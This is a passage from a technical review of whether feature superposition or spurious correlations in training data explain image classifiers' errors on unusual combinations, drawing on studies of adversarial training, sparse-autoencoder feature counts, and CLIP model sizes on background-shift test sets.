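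Regularization could therefore affect a width sweep in two ways, by reducing memorization and by reducing the effective dimension. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered the error of large CelebA networks on the worst group, blond men, and they attributed this to reduced memorization. The same penalty may also have reduced the effective dimension. If so, the error fell even though the features had less room, which would be further evidence that crowding was not the main cause of the error.

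### Training against attacks

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, making them robust might reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks and varied how often features were active in the data, since networks use more superposition when features are rarely active. Vulnerability mostly rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features mattered as well as their number.

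They then used *adversarial training*, which includes attacked examples in the training data. This reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. In the toy experiments, then, more superposition made networks more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

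With real images, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, because they couldn't control superposition directly. They trained SAEs on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. With the same number of active dictionary items, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation.

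Activations that occupy fewer dimensions are easier for an SAE to rebuild from 8, 16 or 32 dictionary items, whatever the angles between the feature directions. If adversarial training reduces the effective dimension, reconstruction could therefore improve even if the feature directions overlap as much as before. This makes SAE error a rather indirect measure of crowding.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the mechanism in the same kind of toy model. The data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong features 30 times as large. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, ordinarily trained networks represented all 100 features. In this example, superposition fell because the network represented fewer features in the same number of dimensions.

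The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attacks. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value close to 6, so a typical input has a length of about 10. The attack can change the input by 10% of that length, or about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. That is about five times what an attacker needs to erase a weak feature or create a false one. Elimadi didn't test image classifiers, whose features don't divide so neatly into strong and weak, but the example shows that less superposition can mean missing features rather than more accurate readings.

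### Counting features in hidden layers

In a hidden layer of a real network, researchers don't know how many features there are. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate an effective number from an SAE. Let $p_i$ be dictionary item $i$'s share of the total activation over many images. The effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

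and the measure of superposition is $\psi = F/m$, the effective number of features per unit. They treat a value above 1 as superposition.

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, so $F$ is highest when the network uses all the items equally. Four items with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one item has 70% of the activation and three others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. In a layer with two units, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. So rare and weak features count for less than common and strong ones.

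To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 units. The measure's values, when computed from SAEs, had a correlation of 0.94 with those computed directly from the networks' weights. In another test, the count levelled off as the SAE's dictionary grew, provided the penalty on activations was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing because the SAE split single features into several. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, rather than as a literal count of features.

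The formula contains no angles, so $\psi$ doesn't measure interference. If "webbed feet" and "forest" are the only two items and are equally active, $F$ is 2 whether their directions are at right angles or have a dot product of −0.6. So $\psi$ can be low even when directions overlap in a way that could hide a gull's feet.

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to check whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. They varied the width of several types of network and the difficulty of the task, using images of handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 classes. The effect went both ways:

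- In the *abundance regime*, where a network has plenty of capacity for its task, adversarial training increased the effective number of features. On two-class tasks, the number rose to as much as twice its original value.
- In the *scarcity regime*, where the task is hard for the network's capacity, adversarial training reduced the number. On ten-class tasks, it fell by up to 60%.

Width could change whether adversarial training reduced or increased a network's number of effective features. Networks with a single hidden layer lost features at 8 units and gained them at 512. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training hardly changed the overall count at a quarter of the standard width and greatly increased it at twice the standard width. At the standard width, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the last layers gained up to four times as many.

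These results seem to conflict with Gorton and Lewis's, but their ResNet-18 had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which could put it in the scarcity regime. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying both measures to the same networks. Either way, robustness and superposition can rise together, so a network's vulnerability to attacks doesn't reliably indicate how crowded its features are.

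$\psi$ is hard to compare across a width sweep because Bereska and colleagues gave each SAE four times as many dictionary items as the layer had units, so the highest possible $F$ rose with width. They avoided this problem by comparing each network with an ordinarily trained version of the same width. That comparison can't show whether $\psi$ falls as ordinary networks get wider, which the width test would need to show.

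### From attacks to natural errors

Most of these experiments concern images that someone altered to fool a network. An attacker can exploit overlaps that would be harmless in a natural image because the attacker can make them add up. Suppose 400 features each change by 0.1, and each overlaps the webbed-feet direction by 0.025, a typical size for random directions in 1,600 dimensions. If the attacker chooses every change so that it weakens the reading, the total effect is

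$$400 \times 0.1 \times 0.025 = 1,$$

which is enough to erase a webbed-feet signal of strength 1. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is only $\sqrt{400} \times 0.1 \times 0.025 = 0.05$. Superposition could therefore explain an adversarial error and contribute almost nothing to the error on an unaltered photograph.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activate unusually many features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, their stronger attack raised the average number of active SAE items from 126 to 351. There is no reason to think that a photograph of a gull in a forest activates nearly three times as many features as other photographs, even if the combination is unusual.

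Even without an attacker, a natural background could produce a milder version of the same effect. Tree trunks, leaves and shade tend to appear together. If ten such features each had an overlap of −0.05 with webbed feet, their combined effect would be −0.5 when all were at full strength. The overlaps would add up this way only if they shared a sign, which could happen if training pushes features of forests away from features of waterbirds. None of these studies measured such overlaps in a classifier with a known spurious feature.

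The accuracy figures from the bottleneck experiments can't answer the question either, because they are averages over all test images and can hide errors in a small group, as they do in Waterbirds. The ResNet-50's constant accuracy on CIFAR-100 is good evidence that widening the output layer doesn't help with typical images, but it could hide a benefit limited to rare combinations.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* tried to connect superposition to mistakes on unaltered images. It used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and 500 artificial pictures of simple objects with 16 possible features: five shapes, six colors and five positions. For each neuron, the researchers took the 30 pictures that activated it most and calculated what share of all the features in them each feature made up. They kept the 1,000 most selective neurons. The superposition score for a pair of features was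 the sum of both features' shares over those neurons.

Pairs with higher scores lay closer together in CLIP's output space. Pictures with one feature from these pairs were also more often closest to the average output for the wrong feature. The paper calls the correlation weak and gives no coefficient.

A more basic problem is that adding the two shares doesn't measure whether the same neurons respond to both features. Suppose one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares. The shares for the pair add up to 2, as they would if both neurons responded equally to red and to squares. The score therefore measures how selective the neurons are for either feature, whether or not the features share neurons. Even a strong correlation between the score and mistakes would be poor evidence of interference. The study also covers only one model at one width, so it can't show whether more width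 would have prevented the mistakes.

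## Comparisons of pretrained vision models of different sizes

CLIP, the model in that study, comes in many sizes, and the trained versions are free to download. Researchers can therefore test them all on images with a misleading cue and check whether the larger ones make fewer mistakes, without having to train any models themselves. The largest of these models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the sweeps on Waterbirds and CelebA.

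Nobody built these models to isolate the effect of width. A larger model is usually deeper as well as wider, and it may also have learned from different images or at a higher resolution. If it makes fewer errors, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Shape against texture

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced a widely used test of this kind. Each image in their *cue-conflict test* combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labeled that picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. A model's *shape bias* is the share of its decisions that follow the shape, counting only the images where it picks one of the two:

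$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}.$$

Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer with a width of 6,144. After finetuning on ImageNet, one version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest that anyone had recorded by 2023. Humans score 96%, and most vision models score about 20–30%.

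This suggests that larger models rely less on a superficial cue, but ViT-22B also had far more training data than most. It was trained on about 4 billion images with 30,000 possible labels, while some of the models in the comparison were trained only on ImageNet. Texture is also an awkward example of a spurious feature, since the texture of elephant skin is normally good evidence that an image shows an elephant.

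The ratio can also mislead. Suppose one model classifies 300 of 1,000 images by shape and 500 by texture, giving a shape bias of 37.5%. If another model classifies the same 300 images by shape but only 100 by texture, its shape bias is 75%, even though it is no better at recognizing shapes. Anything that blurs fine detail could raise the ratio in this way.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three further problems with the original test:

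- The texture cue also carried color and pieces of the other object's outline.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for the texture label.
- Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

An earlier experiment supports the point about the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) varied the amount of texture in the cue-conflict images and found that a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with that amount.

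Burgert and colleagues proposed removing one kind of information at a time and measuring how much accuracy a model keeps. They disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Model | Parameters | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
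|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 5.4 million | 22% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 25.6 million | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 25.6 million | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 28.6 million | 61% | 91% |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 million | 24% | 89% |
| ViT | 86.6 million | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP ViT | 86.6 million | 76% | 95% |
| Humans | – | 76% | 98% |

By this measure, the ResNet-50 with basic training depends much more on local shape than on texture. Model size doesn't predict the results well. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt have almost the same number of parameters, but ConvNeXt keeps more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape is disrupted. Better training made a similar difference between the two ResNet-50s, which have identical widths. Part of that gain may come from training on images with pieces cut out or rearranged, which resemble the shuffled test images. Burgert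 and colleagues think limited capacity may still play a role in the weakest models, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### Unusual backgrounds

Photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds, such as a gull in a forest, can test whether a model relies on spurious correlations. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set covering 45 kinds of animals. It has 7,174 "easy" photographs with common backgrounds and 5,926 "hard" ones with less common backgrounds. One CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

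CLIP can classify these photographs without further training by comparing each image with captions of the form "A photo of ..." for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and choosing the closest match. Wang and colleagues tested 21 released CLIP models this way, six of them trained on the same collection of image–text pairs, LAION-2B. The table below leaves out one of the six, a ViT-B/32, because Wang and colleagues used a model of that design to choose the photographs. In the models' names, the letter stands for the model's size and the number for the side length of each image patch in pixels. The widths and layer counts are those of the standard designs.

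| CLIP model | Width | Layers | Easy error | Hard error | Gap (points) | Hard error ÷ easy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 12 | 26.8% | 46.8% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 1,024 | 24 | 17.8% | 33.7% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 1,280 | 32 | 14.3% | 26.9% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 1,408 | 40 | 13.2% | 26.7% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 1,664 | 48 | 12.4% | 23.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

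The gap between easy and hard photographs nearly halves from the smallest model to the largest, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust to spurious features. But errors fall at about the same rate on both kinds of photograph. From ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14, easy errors fall by 30% and hard errors by 32%, so an unusual background still roughly doubles the larger model's error rate.

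We would expect hard errors to fall faster than easy ones if larger models mainly relied less on backgrounds, or if they mainly had less interference between animal and background features. The nearly constant ratio of hard to easy errors looks more like a general improvement in recognizing animals. However, Wang and colleagues also compared each model's hard accuracy with what its easy accuracy would predict, and larger models still did better. Whether larger models have an advantage specific to unusual backgrounds therefore depends partly on the scale used, and any such advantage is much smaller than the shrinking gap suggests.

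Gaps in accuracy can be especially misleading for weak models. Wang and colleagues found a gap of only 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4, which connects an image model to a language model. That was smaller than the gap for any of the 21 CLIP models, but MiniGPT-4 misclassified 60% of the hard photographs, even with only 20 labels to choose from.

Training data had about as much effect on the gap as size. For a ViT-L/14, the gap was 16.0 points with LAION-2B, 10.2 with the filtered dataset DFN-2B and 9.4 with another filtered dataset, DataComp-1B. Filtering the data reduced the gap below that of ViT-bigG/14, which has about six times as many parameters in its image encoder. Adding data had much less effect. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, which has about a fifth as many pairs as LAION-2B, had a gap of 17.6 points.

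Changing the data can also change which features a model represents and how much they overlap, so this doesn't rule out interference. But it shows that much of the gap can disappear without making the model wider.

Networks trained on ImageNet also had smaller gaps than most of the CLIP models. Four models with nearly the same accuracy on the easy photographs make the comparison fairer:

| Model | Width | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy |
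|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 768 | 85.0% | 70.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 1,024 | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 1,280 | 85.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 768 | 85.0% | 75.0% |

The widest CLIP model does better on the hard photographs than the other CLIP models, but one of the two narrowest models in the table does better than all of them.

The way Wang and colleagues chose the photographs may explain some of this. They picked the easy and hard backgrounds by running one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept only the classes where its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between the two. That model has the largest gap, 30.2 points, partly because the test set consists of its failures. The less another model resembles it, the smaller its gap should be. For that reason, Wang and colleagues left this architecture and this training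 set out of their comparisons of size. But a ViT-B/16 probably still shares more failures with a ViT-B/32 than a ViT-bigG/14 does, which would make the benefit of size look greater than it is.

### Removing the background

The hard photographs might also be harder for reasons unrelated to their backgrounds. To test this, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph. They then cropped the image to the animal and replaced everything around it with gray. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without the background.

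The researchers concluded that the hard photographs may simply be harder by about 8 to 10 points. For instance, an animal away from its usual surroundings might be partly hidden or in an unusual pose. The outlines were also imperfect, and outlines from a different segmentation method left a gap of 12.7 points.

They repeated the test with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input showing where to focus. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that backgrounds don't matter, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels and can use them.

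These results make the trend with size harder to interpret, because a larger model could close some of the gap by getting better at recognizing partly hidden animals, without relying any less on backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues' CounterAnimal results are only for models of size L, so they don't show which part of the gap shrinks as CLIP grows.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a similar objection after examining which parts of CounterAnimal images a CLIP ViT-B/16 uses. The model's accuracy may fall for reasons other than reliance on the background, and it may answer correctly without using the animal.

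Rubinstein and colleagues also compared two sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds, again without training them on it. Worst-group accuracy was 72.9% for a ResNet-50 and 83.6% for a ViT-L/14. With the backgrounds removed, it rose to 92.5% and 96.0%, but these results used whichever of several cutouts from each photograph CLIP matched most strongly with the correct label. When they chose the cutout without using the label, the ViT-L/14 reached only 86.8%. The smaller gap between the models with backgrounds removed may therefore not mean that the larger model's advantage came mostly from coping better with backgrounds.

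Even a perfect cutout couldn't distinguish superposition from a spurious correlation, because removing the forest behind the gull eliminates both the forest's direct effect on the score and its interference with "webbed feet".

### Objects that trigger a label by themselves

Another kind of test shows a classifier the cue without the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. Their best example is a bird feeder. About 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds clearly show a feeder and another 15% show part of one, and ImageNet classifiers label pictures of feeders without birds as "hummingbird". They may do this even when there are bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

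To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues split a ResNet-50's score for each class into a constant and many components:

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \alpha_1(x) + \alpha_2(x) + \dots$$

Each component measures one way in which the last hidden layer's representations of the training images of class $k$ differ from one another. A person looked at ten components per class and the training images that activated them most, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues collected pictures that show only the spurious feature and published them as a test set, Spurious ImageNet.

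Many of these features also misled other classifiers, including vision transformers. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, reduced the dependence on them, but this changed the training data rather than the width. The training data also caused the dependence in the first place, since the feeders were in the training images.

Their remedy also leaves the width unchanged. It zeroes any spurious component that would raise the score, which reduces the feeder's influence with almost no effect on test accuracy. This fits the shortcut explanation well. But as with Menon and colleagues' retrained last layers, the same correction could cancel a false "hummingbird" signal from overlapping directions.

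*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) gives the clearest report of a benefit from size on this kind of test. It compared four versions of CLIP: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. The larger ones were consistently better at telling real examples of a class from spurious distractors, but even they relied on unexpected cues, such as written words in the image or a different meaning of the class name.

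Dreyer and colleagues also found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations when it matched images with captions than when a linear classifier was trained on its image features. In a test on skin lesions, such a classifier relied on features of the background, and correcting this made it more robust. The image encoder has the same width and feature directions with both methods, so at least some of these errors depend on how the classifier weights the features. Some methods may also cancel interference better than others, so overlap between features could still contribute to the errors.

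### The same failures in different models

If spurious correlations in the data cause these errors, models that learn from the same data should fail on the same classes, even if they differ in size and architecture. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spuriosity Rankings* by comparing each model's accuracy, class by class, on images where the usual spurious cues are strong and images where they are weak. The accuracy gaps were correlated between models, so if one model relies heavily on spurious cues for a class, other models usually do too.

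This suggests that the data largely determine which classes fail, but it says less about superposition than it might seem to, for several reasons:

- **A correlation ignores the size of the gaps.** If every gap in a wide model were half as large as in a narrow one, the correlation between the two would be 1. The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit from width.
- **The data can also determine which features overlap.** As in Stevinson and colleagues' repeated runs, features of hummingbirds and bird feeders could overlap in every network and cause the same errors each time.
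- **Some images may be harder for every model.** The remaining gap in CounterAnimal shows that photographs without the usual cues can be difficult for other reasons, which would also produce similar gaps in different models.

Djolonga and colleagues found another correlation that persists as models grow. They trained simple classifiers on the features of ViT-22B and four smaller vision transformers to predict whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling or attractive, labels that occur at different rates for women and men. Size by itself didn't change how much the predictions differed between women and men, because accurate models reproduce the rates in the data. But ViT-22B's accuracy differed less between the two groups. A larger model can become more accurate for both groups and still reproduce a correlation between gender and the label.

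### Which comparisons come closest to isolating width

Some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested differ mainly in one respect. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each difference matters:

| Models | Main difference | Gap between easy and hard (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-L | Width, doubled | 8.30 → 7.65 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | Depth, doubled | 15.37 → 13.57 |
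| ImageNet ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 | Side of each patch, halved | 15.48 → 9.99 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 and 336 pixels | Image resolution | 15.10 → 13.21 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B and DataComp-1B | Training data | 15.96 → 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 on LAION-2B | Width and depth | 15.96 → 12.61 |

Of these changes, doubling the width had the smallest effect. The pairs started from different gaps and the changes aren't equally large, so this isn't a proper ranking. But each of the other changes had a large enough effect to be mistaken for an effect of width in a careless comparison.

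Patch size is easy to overlook because it hardly changes the number of parameters. Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) note in *FlexiViT* that a ViT-B/8 has 85 million parameters and an ImageNet accuracy of 85.6%, while a ViT-B/32 has 87 million parameters and an accuracy of 79.1%. Their layers are equally wide, but the ViT-B/8 divides the image into 16 times as many patches and uses about 18 times as much computation. Dreyer and colleagues compare a ViT-B/32 with a ViT-H/14, so their comparison changes patch size as well as width and depth.

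A larger network can make fewer errors on unusual backgrounds even when its width stays the same. ResNet-101 has the same numbers of channels as ResNet-50 but about twice as many layers. Accuracy rises only from 81.4% with ResNet-50 to 81.8% with ResNet-101 on the easy photographs, but from 66.1% to 68.2% on the hard ones. VGG networks, an older design, also have a smaller gap in accuracy between easy and hard photographs when they have more layers of the same width.

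CLIP and ImageNet models also differ in their training objective, since CLIP learns to match images with captions instead of predicting a fixed set of labels. Wang and colleagues tested the objective separately by finetuning CLIP models on images in which each class usually had a particular background color. Matching images with captions made the models no more robust than ordinary training with labels. The ImageNet models' smaller gaps are therefore probably due more to the data and to how Wang and colleagues selected the photographs.

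The ConvNeXt models are the closest to a width sweep. The S, B and L versions have the same number of layers and the same training images, but the last stage grows from 768 to 1,024 to 1,536 channels. If they all represent the same features, mean squared interference should halve from the narrowest to the widest. Error fell from 20.0% to 18.5% on the hard photographs and from 11.7% to 10.9% on the easy ones, a relative reduction of about 7% in both. Each error rate on the nearly 6,000 hard photographs has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point, so the change in the gap between hard and easy photographs could easily be due to chance.

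This comparison gives little evidence that extra width specifically helps with unusual backgrounds, but interference may already have been weak in the narrowest network, or the wider networks may have represented more features.

At a much larger scale, the best pair to compare is ViT-22B and its predecessor ViT-e, which were trained on the same images with the same patch size. ViT-22B is 3.4 times as wide but has fewer layers, 48 instead of 56. Djolonga and colleagues froze both models and trained a linear classifier on each model's features. ViT-22B's accuracy was only slightly higher on ImageNet, 89.5% compared with 89.3%. The difference was larger on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles, where ViT-22B reached 74.3% and ViT-e 71.5%.

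In this pair, the wider model gains more on unusual photographs than on typical ones. The two models also differ in design details, such as how ViT-22B normalizes its activations and combines its layers. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as their backgrounds, so the extra correct answers could come from better recognition of, for example, a chair lying on its side, with no change in how the model handles the background.

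## Effects of width that fit both explanations or neither

A wider model may do better on unusual photographs because it has learned features that a narrower one lacks. *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* (2024) looked at the ImageNet photographs on which a ViT-L improved most over a ViT-B, leaving out those that the ViT-B could classify when given the image at several scales. Some had ambiguous labels. The others showed rare versions of an object, such as a flute or a television in the form of a sculpture.

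A gull in a forest is a rare example of a waterbird. If extra width helps a network learn rare features, its error on conflict images could fall even if the narrower network had no interference between features.

### Rare features that small models forget

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how small models miss rare features, using artificial tasks and then language models. They did not test image classifiers.

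Their artificial data mix 32 regression tasks, some much more common than others. A network compresses each input into $N$ numbers, and a separate linear decoder for each task computes the answer from them. Every task depends on several features, and all features lie at right angles to one another. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest *utility*,

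$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much its $j$-th feature contributes to the answer.

For example, suppose 95% of the examples come from one task and 5% from another, and in both tasks the $j$-th feature contributes $1/j^2$. The common task's first five features have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 therefore uses all its units for the common task. At width 5, it also learns the rare task's best feature, which removes about 61% of that task's loss. The error on the rare task stays flat up to width 4 and drops at width 5, although the network never represents more features than it has dimensions.

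Training also has to find the rare feature and keep it. Huang and colleagues show why this is difficult with a single unit that has turned slightly from the common task's direction towards the rare one's. If the angle is $\theta_0$ and the next $G$ updates all come from the common task, with step size $\eta$, the angle shrinks to about

$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0 .$$

With a step size of 0.01, 14% of the progress remains after 100 common updates and 0.2% after 300. A second unit solves the problem because each task can then have its own unit.

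To test this in larger networks, the researchers withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained more and built on it.

The researchers then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models differed mainly in width, which ranged from 64 to 4,096 units, although the smallest also had 8 layers instead of 16. The training text included two invented tasks, comparing and adding secret values assigned to words. Examples of these tasks appeared as often as about 1,000 times per batch and as rarely as once every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and could also solve examples not seen in training. With the same total number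 of examples, models learned less well when the gaps between examples were longer.

Huang and colleagues also measured whether updates from ordinary text pointed in the direction that would improve the comparison task. The cosine between the two directions was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. An update with a positive cosine helps the task, so the average of 0.10 is not a sign of damage. The variation between batches is better evidence of damage, because updates in random directions can undo what a model has learned. Random directions have smaller cosines in larger spaces, so we expect less of this variation in wider models.

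### Interference between updates and between features

Huang and colleagues call this process interference, meaning that a training update on one batch undoes what the network learned from another. In the superposition hypothesis, the word instead refers to features interfering with each other when the trained network processes an image. In the artificial tasks, the features are at right angles, so the ones the network represents can be read without distortion, but its updates can still interfere.

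The same process could affect a bird classifier. From one picture of a waterbird on land, a narrow network might start to learn what webbed feet look like among leaves, then lose this as more common pictures change the same weights. A wider network might keep it. The error on gulls in forests would then fall with width, and someone using the width test would attribute the narrow network's errors to superposition, even though that network had no webbed-feet signal for the forest to distort.

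It is unclear how much this matters for Waterbirds. With 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images, a batch of 128 has 1.5 of them on average, and about 78% of batches have at least one. The gaps between their appearances are much shorter than those in the experiments, so forgetting is more likely to affect features that appear in only a few of the 56 images. Huang and colleagues cite Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) as related evidence from vision, but that work concerns models that learn one task after another rather than a mixture.

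### Features that narrow networks never learn

Narrow networks may also fail to learn some features at all. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, looked for such features in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at five widths. A narrow network has fewer units in its last layer, so they combined the last-layer activations of enough narrow networks, each trained from different random weights, to match the wide network's total number of parameters. They then used linear regression to try to predict the activations of the wide network's units from the combined activations.

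| Width | Networks combined | Accuracy of one network | Variance in the wide network's units left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 95.3% | 2.8% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| 1/4 | 16 | 92.7% | 3.8% |
| 1/8 | 64 | 89.3% | 10.2% |
| 1/16 | 254 | 84.3% | 19.1% |

The first row uses a second full-width network as the comparison. With 512 last-layer units, this network predicts the original's activations much better than 254 of the narrowest networks do with about 8,100 units combined. A linear classifier trained on the narrow networks' combined activations was also less accurate than one trained on the wide network's. Its accuracy improved when it was also given the part of the wide network's activations that the narrow networks couldn't predict.

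If the narrow networks had represented the same features as the wide one, with overlaps that varied randomly between runs, combining them should have removed most of the interference, because averaging 254 independent readouts makes random errors about 16 times smaller. The remaining difference suggests that the narrow networks lacked some features. It doesn't fully rule out crowding, because similar features may overlap in every run, as Stevinson and colleagues found for classes, and combining last layers can't restore information that every network lost in an earlier layer.

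Duzgun and colleagues built an artificial task to show how a narrow network can miss a feature for which it has plenty of room. Each input contains five signals, $s_1$ to $s_5$, which are randomly +1 or −1, along with some noise. The label is the sign of

$$s_1 + s_2 + s_3 s_4 s_5 .$$

Detecting $s_1$ alone is enough for 75% accuracy, and detecting $s_2$ as well does not raise it. The other three signals improve accuracy only if the network detects all of them, because the sign of their product is random if any one is unknown.

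A combination of 300 networks with 100 first-layer units each had a test accuracy of 74%, about what $s_1$ and $s_2$ alone would give. A single network with 30,000 units reached 100%. The difference comes from the random starting weights. Few units respond to any given signal at first, and weight decay shrinks those that don't respond. A wide network starts with enough responsive units that some survive until it can use the product, while a narrow network loses them too early. One hundred units are more than enough for five signals, so crowding doesn't explain the difference. But Duzgun and colleagues chose starting weights to make responses rare, so we can't tell from this task how common the effect is.

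In Waterbirds, the background is like $s_1$ because it improves accuracy immediately and on its own. If recognizing a gull requires several cues at once, such as its bill, legs and feet, a narrow network may rely on the background because it never learns the combination. A wider network could learn the combination and rely less on the background. The error would then fall with width even though it came from a spurious correlation, contrary to the width test's third assumption.

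Extra features do not always improve accuracy. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) compared CIFAR-10 networks with 64 and 2,048 units in the final hidden layer, and scaled their other layers to match. In maps of the activations, the wide network separated cars by color and horses by the direction they faced, though the direction a horse faces doesn't help to identify it as a horse. The wide network's accuracy was 82%, compared with 83% for the narrow one.

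Width can also have opposite effects on different images. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that larger networks did better on many CIFAR-10 images but worse on others. An error curve averaged over images could therefore combine several mechanisms.

### Overlap that helps

Overlap and spurious correlations can also be parts of the same mechanism. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words in passages of text. The vocabulary had 10,000 words, and the networks used the same ReLU design as the earlier toy models.

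Words that often occurred together tended to get directions close to each other, so "December", for example, increased the readout for "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its readout was about 0.2 instead of 1. The surrounding words brought the readout closer to 1 in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas". But the network reconstructs "Christmas" poorly in an unusual context, much as a bird classifier might fail to recognize a gull in a forest.

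For example, suppose a bird classifier has directions for "waterbird" (the visible traits of the bird itself) and "water", each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. Suppose also that a later layer reads "waterbird" by projecting onto the "waterbird" direction, and that all other features are at right angles to that direction.

| Image | Readout for "waterbird" |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.3 |
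| Waterbird in a forest | 1.0 |
| Landbird on water | 0.3 |
| Landbird in a forest | 0 |

If the classifier answers "waterbird" when the readout is above ½, it gets all four right. But suppose a branch or a wave partly hides a gull, so that the "waterbird" feature has a strength of only 0.4. The readout is then 0.7 on water, where the classifier is right, but 0.4 in a forest, where it is wrong. A landbird that looks a little like a waterbird, with a feature strength of 0.3, gets a readout of 0.6 on water and is also mislabeled.

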